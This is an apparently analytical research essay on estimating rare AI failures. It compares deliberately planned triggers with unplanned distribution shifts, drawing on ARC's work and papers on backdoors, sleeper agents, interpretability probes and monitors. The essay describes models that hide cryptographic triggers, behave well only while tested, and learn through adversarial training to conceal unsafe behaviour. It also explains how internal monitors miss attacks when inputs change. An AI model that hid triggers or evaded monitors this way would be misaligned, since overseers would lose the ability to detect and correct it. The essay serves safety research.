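For full-sized language models, importance sampling is still the practical choice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes creating unsafe versions of a model that produce harmful answers more often, and then reweighting their outputs. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the method estimates the chance of a harmful answer to one query. The randomness is in the model's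 choice of words, so someone still has to decide which queries to examine.

### Covering inputs that nobody has seen

Even with a working estimator for trained models, developers would still have to give it a distribution that included future inputs. The simplest proposal is to add noise to the training inputs. In the one-number example, doubling the standard deviation raises the share of flagged inputs from 0.13% to 6.7%, so crudely widening the distribution can make a failure much easier to detect. At the extreme, a distribution that gives every possible input the same probability must include every failing input. But ARC warns that the failures it contains might be highly unrealistic and make up only a small fraction of those likely to occur in practice. For example, randomly scrambling the words of an invoice will almost never produce a message that grants payment authority.

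A red team can supply more plausible inputs, and ARC proposes treating the team's whole procedure as a distribution. Suppose the team has an AI system rewrite training inputs, with random numbers determining each rewrite. Every input the procedure could produce then has a definite probability. Developers would normally run the procedure and look for failures, whereas an estimator would calculate the probability that it produces an input on which the model fails. If that probability were one in a trillion, running the procedure would almost certainly find nothing, but a good enough estimate would still be above zero.

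Randomizing details that testers cannot fake, as Hilton suggested for the model that waits for 2032, works in a similar way. Suppose a convincing 2032 depends on three details, each with 1,000 plausible values. Only one random document in a billion would have all three correct. But by analyzing the model's internals, testers might find three neurons that each respond to one detail, and learn that the model would misbehave if all three were active, without knowing what activates any of them.

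Testers still have to choose which details to randomize. A listener at the talk pointed out that nobody would have predicted from human evolution that people would like ice cream, or that it would have to be frozen. Hilton answered with the example of the president's name. Randomizing a detail like this helps only if testers know that it matters, even if they don't know what its value will be. Before an unplanned shift, they usually don't know which details matter. For example, testers who don't think to vary the permissions of the banks' agent may leave out payment authority.

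Developers may also be able to specify a distribution without being able to draw an example from it. "Inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros" is a precise description, although finding such an input may be infeasible. ARC wants its methods to handle a model that behaves catastrophically when it receives the factors of RSA-2048, a large number used as a factoring challenge, even if the developers can't factor the number. This approach suits a trigger with an exact mathematical definition, but "messages from tools that do not exist yet" doesn't define a distribution until someone specifies what the tools will return.

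Hilton's reply about adversarial distributions was that adversarial training faces the same difficulty. That comparison is fair, and estimation requires less foresight, because a red team has to construct a failing input while an estimator needs only a distribution that contains one somewhere. But Hilton's reply gives no reason to think that an ordinary distribution represents an adversarial one, and no way to measure what a distribution leaves out. Later in the talk, Hilton said that developers would probably also adjust the distribution to make rare failures more likely, which would help within the range of distributions they can describe.

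Widening D also changes what the estimate means. A failure probability of one in a trillion on a deliberately broad distribution mainly indicates that a failure condition exists, not how often the model will fail in use. Developers then have to find out what the condition is and how common it will become. ARC accepts that its proposals would miss some cases, such as a deceptive model that knows of a future opportunity its testers cannot construct. ARC hopes eventually to understand the inputs as well as the AI system does.

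### Learning the data from samples

Developers can't learn from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer accepts that they have to measure this. He proposes learning the source of the data from samples and analyzing only the model mechanistically, because training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature's parameters in this way.

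In Winer's simplest example, inputs come from a Gaussian with a known spread but an unknown mean. Developers estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the model's average output under the fitted distribution. Suppose the model is the detector that flags inputs above 3, and the true mean is 0. A test on 1,000 inputs will flag only one or two, so a failure rate estimated from that count will typically be off by about 86%. Developers can use the same inputs to estimate the mean to within about 0.03, and the failure rate calculated from that mean will typically be off by only about 10%.

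The improvement depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. If extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian, the calculated rate will be too low, and a better estimate of the mean will not correct the error. Winer expects that any such method will need some prior assumptions about the distribution's form. He suggests that a more realistic form might be a Gaussian passed through a generative model. ARC has spent very little time on the problem, though Winer now considers it a series of bounded technical questions.

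Winer still bars developers from extrapolating from the model's observed behavior, but lets them assume that unseen inputs come from the same source as the observed ones. That assumption fails under distribution shift. If next year's inputs have a mean of 3, the detector will flag half of them, and developers could not learn this from any number of this year's samples.

Separating the data from the model is still useful when developers can describe how the data will change. For the banks' agent, an analysis of the model could supply the failure rate when the agent has payment authority, and the vendor's business plan could supply a forecast of how common that authority will become. Multiplying the two gives the failure probability after the launch, without samples from that period. The vendor can use the forecast in place of a frequency learned from old samples, and the analysis of the agent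 remains valid.

The vendor can do this only if its description of the inputs includes permissions and distinguishes the kinds of payment that matter. A new tool may introduce inputs that the description cannot represent. The method also does not help when the world changes but the inputs and outputs stay the same, as with the town below the dam. The estimate would not change, because the samples, the model and the detector would all be the same.

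Inputs written by other AI systems give reason to doubt both the division's accuracy and the reason for making it. Winer allows one exception to his claim about nature, for "fears of data poisoning", or deliberate tampering with data. But an agent today may also read messages from other agents, web pages written by language models and reports from automated tools. Training has optimized the systems that write these inputs as heavily as the system that reads them. During the Hugging Face incident, messages from other agents helped take OpenAI's models outside their usual conditions.

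Most AI-written text is not meant to fool anyone, and samples may represent it well for a while. But the company behind another AI system can replace it overnight, and old samples would provide little information about its successor. The other system may also write differently in circumstances that the samples do not cover. A developer who relied on samples of its messages would be making the same inference about that system that they cannot make about their own model under mechanistic estimation.

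One solution would be to analyze both systems as a single network, much as ARC does with a generator. Samples would then only need to cover the inputs that reach the pair from outside. But this requires the other system's weights, which a competitor is unlikely to share. When the other system is a copy of the developer's own model, the weights are available, but the presumption of independence is harder to justify. One copy may base a message on a calculation that the other repeats when reading it. An estimator that treated the two calculations as unrelated would make the same mistake as the layer-by-layer method, which assigned a 50% probability to an output that was certain.

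## Planned triggers and unplanned shifts compared

Mechanistic estimation, which analyzes a model's internals, might cope better with unplanned shifts than with planned triggers in two senses. It might give developers a more accurate estimate, or it might add more to what ordinary testing shows. One can be true without the other. Once testers gave the banks' agent payment authority, 20 trials were almost certain to expose the failure, so analyzing the agent's weights would have added little. No number of trials would expose a model that waits for the solution to a hard cryptographic puzzle, so even a quite inaccurate analysis of that model could be a great improvement on testing.

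ARC treats deceptive alignment as one kind of distribution shift and does not rank the two problems, so much of this comparison is inference. Accuracy is probably easier to achieve for unplanned shifts than for planned triggers when developers can at least roughly describe the new conditions, and harder when they cannot. The gain over testing is probably larger for planned triggers, except when a wrong goal already drives the model's behavior in training.

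### A trigger chosen to be out of reach

*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes an example from Christiano in which a model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves badly only when it sees a solution. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, and nobody could factor it when Christiano built the example. Even testers who understood the trigger perfectly could not make the model misbehave without factoring the number themselves. The model can check a proposed answer with a single multiplication, so a fake one would not work.

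Commenters on that post suggested editing the model instead. If its weights contain a circuit for "if RSA-2048 is factored, behave badly", testers could shorten the circuit to "behave badly" and see what happens. But the model might implement the condition in a scrambled form, and determining whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general. Showing that a model would misbehave under some condition is also not enough, because the condition might be impossible. For example, mathematicians strongly suspect that some input has a SHA-512 hash of all zeros, but they have not proved it.

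Research on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker builds into a model, shows how much the attacker gains by choosing the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) uses digital signatures to alter a model so that no feasible search can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. For one type of training, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the whole network and its training data. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that a defender cannot in general do better than chance, because an attacker can take two functions that agree on most inputs and use a point where they disagree as the trigger. To make defense possible, the paper assumes that a random process picks the trigger before the attacker builds the altered function.

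An unplanned shift resembles the random trigger more than the chosen one. The vendor didn't design its payments product to be hard to simulate, and testers could have simulated it easily. Nobody obfuscated the part of the agent that mishandles payments, either. Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated a model's weights. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each structure as it forms, which should be easier when nobody has obfuscated anything.

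Testing does partly select the condition, however, because developers repair the failures they find, and those that remain are mostly ones their tests did not reach. Suppose a model has ten failure conditions, five that occur once in 100 inputs and five that occur once in 10 million. A test on 100,000 inputs will expose the common ones, and retraining may remove them. If it does, the remaining five are all rare under D, although neither the model nor anyone else arranged this. This selection is much weaker than cryptography, because testers could have produced the remaining conditions but did not try them.

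### Crude imitations

Hilton's 2032 model notices when testers have edited the dates on old newspapers because its plan depends on not being fooled. An agent that has only learned to pay every invoice has no reason to check whether a situation is faked. Testers could tell it that it now has payment authority and give it a crudely forged invoice, and it would pay.

That contrast is an inference, but experiments on models with planted triggers support half of it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, quotes Anthropic's 2024 finding that adversarial training can teach such models to recognize their triggers better, which hides the unsafe behavior instead of removing it. Training on imperfect imitations of the real trigger may therefore make a guarded model more selective about when it behaves unsafely.

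A model without a plan may still recognize that it is being tested. According to *Returning to ARC*, current AI systems are fully aware that developers are evaluating them. Claude Mythos 5 also acted on a mistaken belief that its surroundings were simulated. Crude imitations of real situations should work best for testing failures that do not depend on whether the situation seems real, such as a habit of paying every invoice.

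When conditions are easy to produce, or the model accepts poor imitations of them, every method is more accurate, so mechanistic estimation adds less. Suppose a rough imitation of payment authority convinces the agent 5% of the time, and the agent fails in 20% of the cases where it is convinced. The failure rate in the test is then 1%, and 300 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, which would show the developer that there is a problem without any analysis of the weights.

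### A wrong goal that is already at work

The best reason to expect an extra gain from mechanistic estimation is that a misgeneralized goal shapes what a model does in training. The CoinRun agent headed right on every level. A full explanation of its high scores would have to include both the agent's tendency to go right and the levels' placement of the coin at the right-hand end. An estimator that kept that tendency but let the coin appear anywhere would predict that the agent usually runs past the coin. Testing on the original levels could not support that prediction, because an agent that pursued the coin would have earned the same scores.

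Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that if he understood mechanistically why a model's predictions are good on the training set, he could predict when its accuracy would deteriorate under a distribution shift. He expects mechanistic methods to be much more efficient than empirical ones at predicting behavior outside the training distribution. In a discussion of chess programs below the post, he says that an explanation of a program's performance should help people find certain adversarial examples, because they could identify the assumptions the performance depends on and then violate them.

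Christiano's illustration is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, which is closer to a planned trigger. His claim covers both planned triggers and unplanned shifts, since a model that checks whether the year is 2032 runs that check on every training input, and the check is part of the reason it behaves well. But the behavior that follows a positive result never runs during training. With a misgeneralized goal, the whole mechanism runs during training, so an explanation of training behavior should contain more of what the model will do later. This difference is an inference from Christiano's claim, not part of it.

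Even a finished explanation would not list the dangerous conditions. Christiano says that ARC's system would give a lower probability of winning in games where a chess program was not trying, but would never report that the program "is not trying". To detect a takeover attempt, developers could ask how likely an incident would be to look terrible if they investigated it, and the answer should jump when an attempt begins. A person or a search procedure still has to supply the game or the incident, just as someone has to let the coin move before the CoinRun prediction appears.

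ARC cannot yet do this even for the simplest trained networks. Christiano says that fully explaining the very small models in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Knowing the inputs "as well as the AI system"

ARC hopes to catch triggers that testers cannot construct by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the system has information that it will encounter such a trigger, the estimate should include that information.

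ARC's record of training would supply that knowledge, because each time training teaches the model a fact, the explanation gains the same fact. In Winer's example, a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. If the model's harmful plan relied on this fact, the estimate of catastrophe would reflect the danger even if no human knew the chemistry. ARC argues that this should be computationally feasible because the training process selected the model, so at least one process using that much compute has all the information about how the selection happened.

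A system that plans to act in 2032 must represent both the signal and some expectation of seeing it. An estimate that met ARC's standard would include this expectation, even if testers could not fake the year. But the banks' agent does not expect the vendor to launch a payments product, so an estimate could include everything the agent knows about its future and still miss the launch. Planned triggers are therefore the easier problem in this respect, because meeting the standard in full would protect developers from a system that plans ahead but not from a change that nobody foresaw.

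David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reached a similar conclusion about accidental misbehavior. He expects that a model usually contains no information, in any form, about how often something will trigger its misbehavior, so he doubts that ARC's methods can produce a useful estimate of that frequency. For most purposes, he accepts failures too rare for ordinary red-teaming to find, but he is less comfortable with them in a system that runs critical infrastructure or an autonomous military unit.

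Matolcsi also doubts that the standard is well defined. "What the model knows" might refer to everything that training has built into the weights, but he spent a year at ARC trying to understand this idea and still could not explain it. The phrase might instead mean the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own signal. That probability would be very useful to developers, but the model uses it when it makes its plan, and following a distribution of inputs through the network does not obviously reveal it. Developers would then have to extract a belief that the model would rather conceal, a problem ARC had already been studying as *eliciting latent knowledge*. If Matolcsi is right, the advantage for planned triggers exists only in principle.

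Christiano responded in 2026 with a more concrete target. The estimator's description of the environment should contain everything needed to predict the model's training loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. A model learns about its environment because the knowledge reduces this loss, so such a description would contain at least everything the model could have learned. This target avoids the need to define what a model "knows". It also makes the limit for unplanned shifts clearer, because a product that does not exist has no effect on the training loss, and so nothing in the procedure would lead the estimator to learn about it.

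### Correlations that lie in the world

Developers can correctly identify what triggers a behavior and still misjudge how often it will occur. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Developers can take only 10,000 samples, and each property appears in two of them. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But people who write extremely unkind prompts may also care little about truth or necessity. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

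This correlation comes from the people who write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no trace of it. By Matolcsi's account, ARC replied that nobody could hope to do better, because the explanation should include the correlation if the model has learned it, and otherwise the estimator doesn't need information that the model lacks. He found the reply reasonable but thought it meant giving up on predicting how often ordinary misbehavior would occur.

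That answer suits planned triggers better than unplanned shifts. A planner must have some grasp of its signal to recognize it, but an agent can fail under a combination of conditions without having learned that they go together.

In 2025, ARC expected to treat some facts about a model's own computations as regularities that needed no explanation. Matolcsi worried that "the model behaves nicely when asked" might count as one of them, which would let deception go undetected. Christiano now says that ARC instead aims to explain everything inside a purely computational system. It will accept unexplained regularities only in data from an unknown source, and he wants those to be simple, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an estimator designed to favor simple facts would not use it as a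 starting assumption.

This reply is stronger against deception than against a changed world, because it gives developers a principled way to avoid assuming that a model will behave well but still lets them assume that past regularities in the data will continue. Christiano acknowledges the issue in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, where he says that learned hypotheses about the data "do need to generalize well". Those hypotheses may fail under an unplanned shift. Hilton came to agree with Matolcsi that ARC could not avoid the problem of real-world regularities in any realistic application to alignment, though he expected the problem to become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

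### New tools and untrained behavior

Some future inputs depend on systems that developers cannot sample. Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random English words, to write at least 100 words and end with a death threat. He thinks this can't be estimated reliably because the model could reach that ending in too many unlikely ways. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds. Tools that don't exist yet are even harder to account for, because their outputs are missing from any distribution that developers construct.

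Matolcsi thinks it is hard enough to describe a complex distribution in which every example is realistic. Developers would also have to guess that a model might misbehave on it, without being able to point to a single suspicious input. With a planned trigger, testers who found a neuron that checks the president's name would have a reason to vary the name. With an unplanned shift, such as the arrival of a tool that did not exist during training, the weights contain no such check for testers to find.

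Many new tools combine familiar elements, so this obstacle is smaller than it seems. A payments tool, for example, involves permissions, recipients and amounts of money, all of which appear in existing text. Developers who include these elements in D may capture most of what matters about the tool without knowing its design.

It is also hard to estimate how a model will respond to conditions that had no influence on its training. An estimator needs a default assumption for anything its explanation does not cover, usually the presumption of independence. Winer warns that an estimator built on such assumptions "could have terrible performance". ARC replies that when a default fails badly, it does so for some structural reason, which someone could add to the explanation.

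Watching the training process might reveal that reason when the behavior occurs on trained inputs. Training has not shaped the model's response to a wholly new input, so watching it may reveal less. The default assumption would then be that the response is more or less random, and random behavior almost never produces a catastrophe. But the model may respond to the new input with planning abilities that training did shape, and it could then skillfully pursue a wrong goal, which is the case between accident and deception. No experiment on a large model has settled how often this would happen.

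The matching sampling principle does not rule out such an error even in theory. It requires a mechanistic method to match random sampling on average over many contexts, and ARC explains that it could not require accuracy in every one. The average squared error may be as large as ε² times the average variance of the output, where 1/ε² is the number of samples to match. With 10,000 samples and an average variance of 0.01, the limit is one in a million. An estimator could answer 0 where the correct answer is 1 in one context in a million and stay within the limit. If a product launch then made that context common, the guarantee would not prevent frequent errors. Random sampling within that context would be accurate, but only once developers could draw samples from it.

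Christiano expects an explanation of a trillion-parameter model to answer typical questions about the model, but says that a very specific question may need extra advice roughly as long as the question. Developers could perhaps supply that advice for a new condition they can describe, but if nobody has described the condition, there is no specific question for the advice to address.

### Two estimates worked through

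Suppose an analysis of an AI agent finds that it fails whenever three features are active together. One indicates that no person has replied for hours, another that the task has no permitted solution, and the third that a password to an outside system is within reach. In testing, each is active in one run in 1,000. Independence gives

Pr(failure) = (1/1,000)³ = 1 in 10⁹.

The developer then sells the agent for long autonomous work. In long runs, the agent works alone for hours, has time to exhaust the permitted solutions and comes across more passwords, so all three features are active in 1% of these runs. The failure rate is now 10 million times the estimate, although the analysis found the correct mechanism.

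Even a few long runs in the test distribution would have made the estimate wrong. If one tested run in 100,000 were long, the failure rate in testing would be about 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in a billion, and long runs would cause about 99% of the failures. The frequency of each feature would barely change, and a test of 100,000 runs would include only about one long run, so developers would be unlikely to notice the correlation in their data.

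By contrast, consider a model that misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals one particular 256-bit string. An estimator that treats the hash as random gives the trigger a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. That estimate is good enough for ordinary inputs, but if an accomplice later sends an input that produces that string in one message in a million, the estimate will be too low by a factor of about 10⁷¹.

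| | Three features | Hash trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimate before the change | 1 in 10⁹ | About 1 in 10⁷⁷ |
| 100,000 random tests before the change | Almost certainly no failures | No failures |
| Testers who know the mechanism | Can arrange all three features | Cannot find the input |
| Failure rate in the new conditions | 1% of long runs | As often as someone sends the input |
| Random tests in the new conditions | 300 long runs have a 95% chance of a failure | Useful only if the tests include the signal |

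Neither estimate accurately predicts the failure rate after the change, but the three-feature estimate is closer, and developers can correct it with a few hundred long runs. Analyzing the weights adds more over testing for the hash trigger, because the analysis might reveal the trigger and testing never will. For the three features, the analysis lets developers find the problem earlier, but ordinary tests will also reveal it as soon as someone tries the agent on long tasks.

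That head start may matter a great deal if the first long run in use could be catastrophic. It depends on the analysis including the mechanism, because a developer who received only the number 1 in 10⁹ would have no reason to test long runs.

### Safety figures, warnings and training signals

How the two problems compare depends on what developers want from an estimate. If they want a safety figure to justify a release, it has to describe the inputs that the model will receive. Mechanistic estimation alone cannot supply that figure for either problem, because how often the trigger or the new condition occurs depends on events outside the model. Unplanned shifts are easier to estimate when the change is foreseeable. A vendor can forecast how many runs will be long, but not when an accomplice will send a secret signal. If the change is unforeseeable, the developer has no forecast to use and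 could claim a low failure rate only within stated conditions of use.

To provide a warning, as ARC argues, an estimator only has to identify conditions under which a model might deliberately act catastrophically. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10 million can do this if it points testers to the three features, since they can then create all three and watch what the model does. Mechanistic estimation could therefore provide useful warnings about both planned triggers and unplanned shifts, but it offers more that testing cannot provide when the trigger is planned.

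A very small probability estimate is a poor warning by itself. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens for only one combination. The guess that a random combination never opens it has a tiny error but gives no information about the lock. False alarms cause a similar problem. If the catastrophe detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a billion, the three-feature failure would only double the estimated rate, and the hash trigger would have no visible effect. ARC acknowledges that such false alarms could make a deceptive model impossible to distinguish from a benign one. Developers would need to see which mechanism produced the estimate, or compare it with the estimate for a model they trust.

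Matolcsi finds an estimate more promising as a training signal than as a safety figure. Training would push the estimate down on the worst input distributions an attacker could find. These distributions don't have to imitate real use, so an error in the frequency matters less. Suppose the agent always fails when all three features are present, and training reduces that failure rate to 1 in 1,000. Failures in long runs then fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, even if the estimator never learned that long runs bring the features together.

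Wu and Hilton point out that using importance sampling in this way is essentially ordinary adversarial training, since it trains the model on failing inputs that a search has found. Methods that estimate the probability without such inputs would be new. They would help most where the search fails, as with the hash trigger, but the signal may be too weak to use there. Matolcsi argues that any constructed distribution would give the factors of RSA-2048 an astronomically low probability, so the signal would be lost in the noise. Hilton listed this among the objections that concerned him most.

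Developers could train on the logarithm of the estimate, so that a reduction from 1 in 10⁹ to 1 in 10¹⁰ counts as much as one from 10% to 1%. This would strengthen the signal but also magnify errors in the estimate. They could instead describe the trigger's distribution without sampling from it, as Hilton suggests for hashes. The trigger has a probability of 1 under the distribution "pairs of whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048". But someone must first know that those factors are the trigger. An analysis of the weights might reveal this, unless the model has scrambled the check.

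For unplanned shifts, the greater danger is that training will lower the estimated risk without making the model safer. Matolcsi warns that an unreliable estimator can lead to this. If training halved the frequency of each of the three features under D, the estimate would fall by a factor of eight. But the agent might be no safer on long runs, which could still activate all three features in 1% of cases. Developers could check for this by keeping some long runs out of training and testing the agent on them afterward, but only if they had already thought of long runs.

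## Experiments on predicting behavior in new conditions from a model's internals

The most direct way to compare planned triggers with unplanned shifts would be to estimate a model's failure rate before its circumstances change, then count its failures afterward. Wu and Hilton instead tested their estimators on the same distributions that the estimates described, and Wu and colleagues did not make this comparison with their method for random networks either. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri present a newer method for language models. They estimate how often Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, complies with harmful requests that it almost always refuses. They blend its output scores with those of a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse, measure compliance in blends where it is common, and extend the trend back to the original model. The method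 distinguished requests that never succeeded in 100,000 attempts from those that sometimes did, using up to 30 times fewer runs than random sampling. But it changes only the model and keeps the requests the same, so it also doesn't test whether an estimate holds in new conditions.

The nearest evidence on unplanned shifts comes from experiments that predict whether a model will answer an altered question correctly.

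### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether knowing how a model solves a task helps predict its failures on unfamiliar versions of that task. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. The five tasks were finding the unrepeated name in a short story, judging whether a price fell within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

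The researchers altered each task in two ways that left the correct method unchanged. For example, they replaced American names with those of Chinese poets, or added a fifth exam option stating that the correct answer was A. The ten changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

Their main prediction method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether an answer came from the mechanism that normally produces correct ones. In the city task, the researchers found that the model stores the country in its middle layers, at the end of the city's name. To check an answer about a new city, they copied the new city's stored value into the model's processing of prompts about cities it had already placed correctly. If the model gave the new city's answer for those prompts, the stored value determined the answer, and the method predicted that the answer was correct.

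*Value probing* takes less compute. It trains a simple classifier to read the value the model has stored, such as a country, and predicts that the model's answer is correct if the classifier is confident. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer. They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on examples of right and wrong answers. One probe used the activity at the end of the prompt, whether or not that activity helped produce the answer. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

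| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese instead of American | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities, examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exams, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
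| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. The probe scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions but lost most of its predictive power when the currency symbol was new. Many internal features were associated with correct answers on familiar prompts, but few were on unfamiliar prompts, and those few were mostly the features that caused the answers.

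Counterfactual simulation had a greater advantage over confidence when a change reduced the model's accuracy more. In one series of tests, the prompt included two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

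All of this depended on first finding the right mechanism, and Huang and colleagues used mechanisms that earlier researchers had proposed and verified. For the exams, they knew roughly how the model selects among the listed options but not how it reasons about law or algebra. On unaltered exam questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 against 0.810).

Researchers can also misidentify the mechanism behind a behavior without noticing. A *circuit* is a part of a network that produces a particular behavior. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran standard circuit-finding tools on a dataset whose examples relied on different mechanisms. The tools could merge these mechanisms into a single circuit that reproduced the model's behavior about as faithfully as separate circuits did. A developer with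 a merged circuit might not realize that the model handled a few test cases differently from the rest, and a distribution shift could make those cases common.

A simpler method checks whether a model uses the same units in new conditions, without requiring anyone to understand the mechanism. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 open models. For each model, they identified the 1% of units that contributed most to solving sums written in digits (the digit circuit), then measured how much the model used those units for sums written in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75).

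On individual sums, a model that barely used its digit circuit almost always got the answer wrong, but a model that used it heavily could still fail for other reasons. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer predicted success about as well as circuit use did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian. The researchers have no theory of when circuit use should predict correct answers, so it is hard to rely on under a new kind of shift.

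Nobody chose the changes in either study to evade detection, so in that respect they resemble unplanned shifts. But both studies predict a loss of competence, and a model with a misgeneralized goal remains competent. If the banks' agent paid a fraudulent invoice, checking that the usual mechanism was working would not reveal the problem.

The methods also assess a particular answer after the question arrives, so they are closer to monitors than to estimates made before release. Huang and colleagues tested them on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be for rare failures. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. On a balanced test, nine out of ten alarms are correct, but if the model fails once in a million cases, only about one alarm in 110,000 is.

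### Editing the goals of a maze-solving network

The older *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for goals rather than competence in one of the maze networks from Langosco and colleagues' cheese experiments. When the cheese could be outside the top-right region where it was placed in training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

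In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A rule based on three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. But Mini and colleagues fitted this rule to mazes where the cheese had already moved, which a developer who had only the original mazes could not have done.

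They found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that tracked the location of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. Replacement activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. By raising one value out of 32,768, they could often send the network to a location they had chosen.

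These channels represent the cheese, which was the intended goal. The researchers had less success with the corner, which was the wrong goal. Adding a pattern of activity they had calculated made the network more likely to head there, but subtracting the same pattern did not make it less likely. They also had not found all the parts of the network that direct it toward the cheese, since moving the real cheese redirected the network more effectively than editing the 11 channels did.

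An estimator based on what they found would therefore have been incomplete even for this network, which had 3.5 million parameters and two easily named goals. A complete account of a large language model is much further away. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritizes work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

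According to Lindsey, complete explanations have proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors but does not yet trust them as its main defense. It wants monitors that read internal activity partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mechanistic estimation could still work, because ARC's explanations do not have to be readable by people, but developers do not have a finished explanation of a large model from which to calculate its failure rate.

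### Detectors that weaken when inputs change

A monitor has to keep working when its inputs change, though it does not need a complete explanation of the model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, of up to about a million tokens. Users might easily cause this shift unintentionally, for example by pasting in a whole codebase.

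| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages a score over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learns which tokens to weight most ("attention") | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Adds up the highest scores from 20 detectors | 9.51% | 0% | 82.14% |

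Averaging a probe's scores across a long prompt hides a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Using the highest score avoids this, but a longer prompt creates more chances for a harmless passage to score as suspicious, and one version flagged most harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts largely solved this problem but multiplied the training cost by 22. A probe that used the highest-scoring stretch of text did nearly as well without that training.

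These probes detect misuse in users' requests, not a model's own goals, so the results are better evidence about probes than about catastrophic AI behavior. They still show that an internal detector can fail badly after a harmless-looking change such as longer prompts. The researchers could repair the probes because they knew that prompts would get longer and could build examples. The redesign helped specifically with length, and the probe that used the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens still missed 42% of attacks that an AI system had rewritten as part of a story.

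### Harmful and harmless novelty

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to work without anyone naming the change in advance. Developers explain why a model behaves well on trusted examples, then flag any output it produces for a different reason. In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. In the trusted examples, the camera shows the diamond because it is there. If the AI later steals the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, the same image appears for a different reason.

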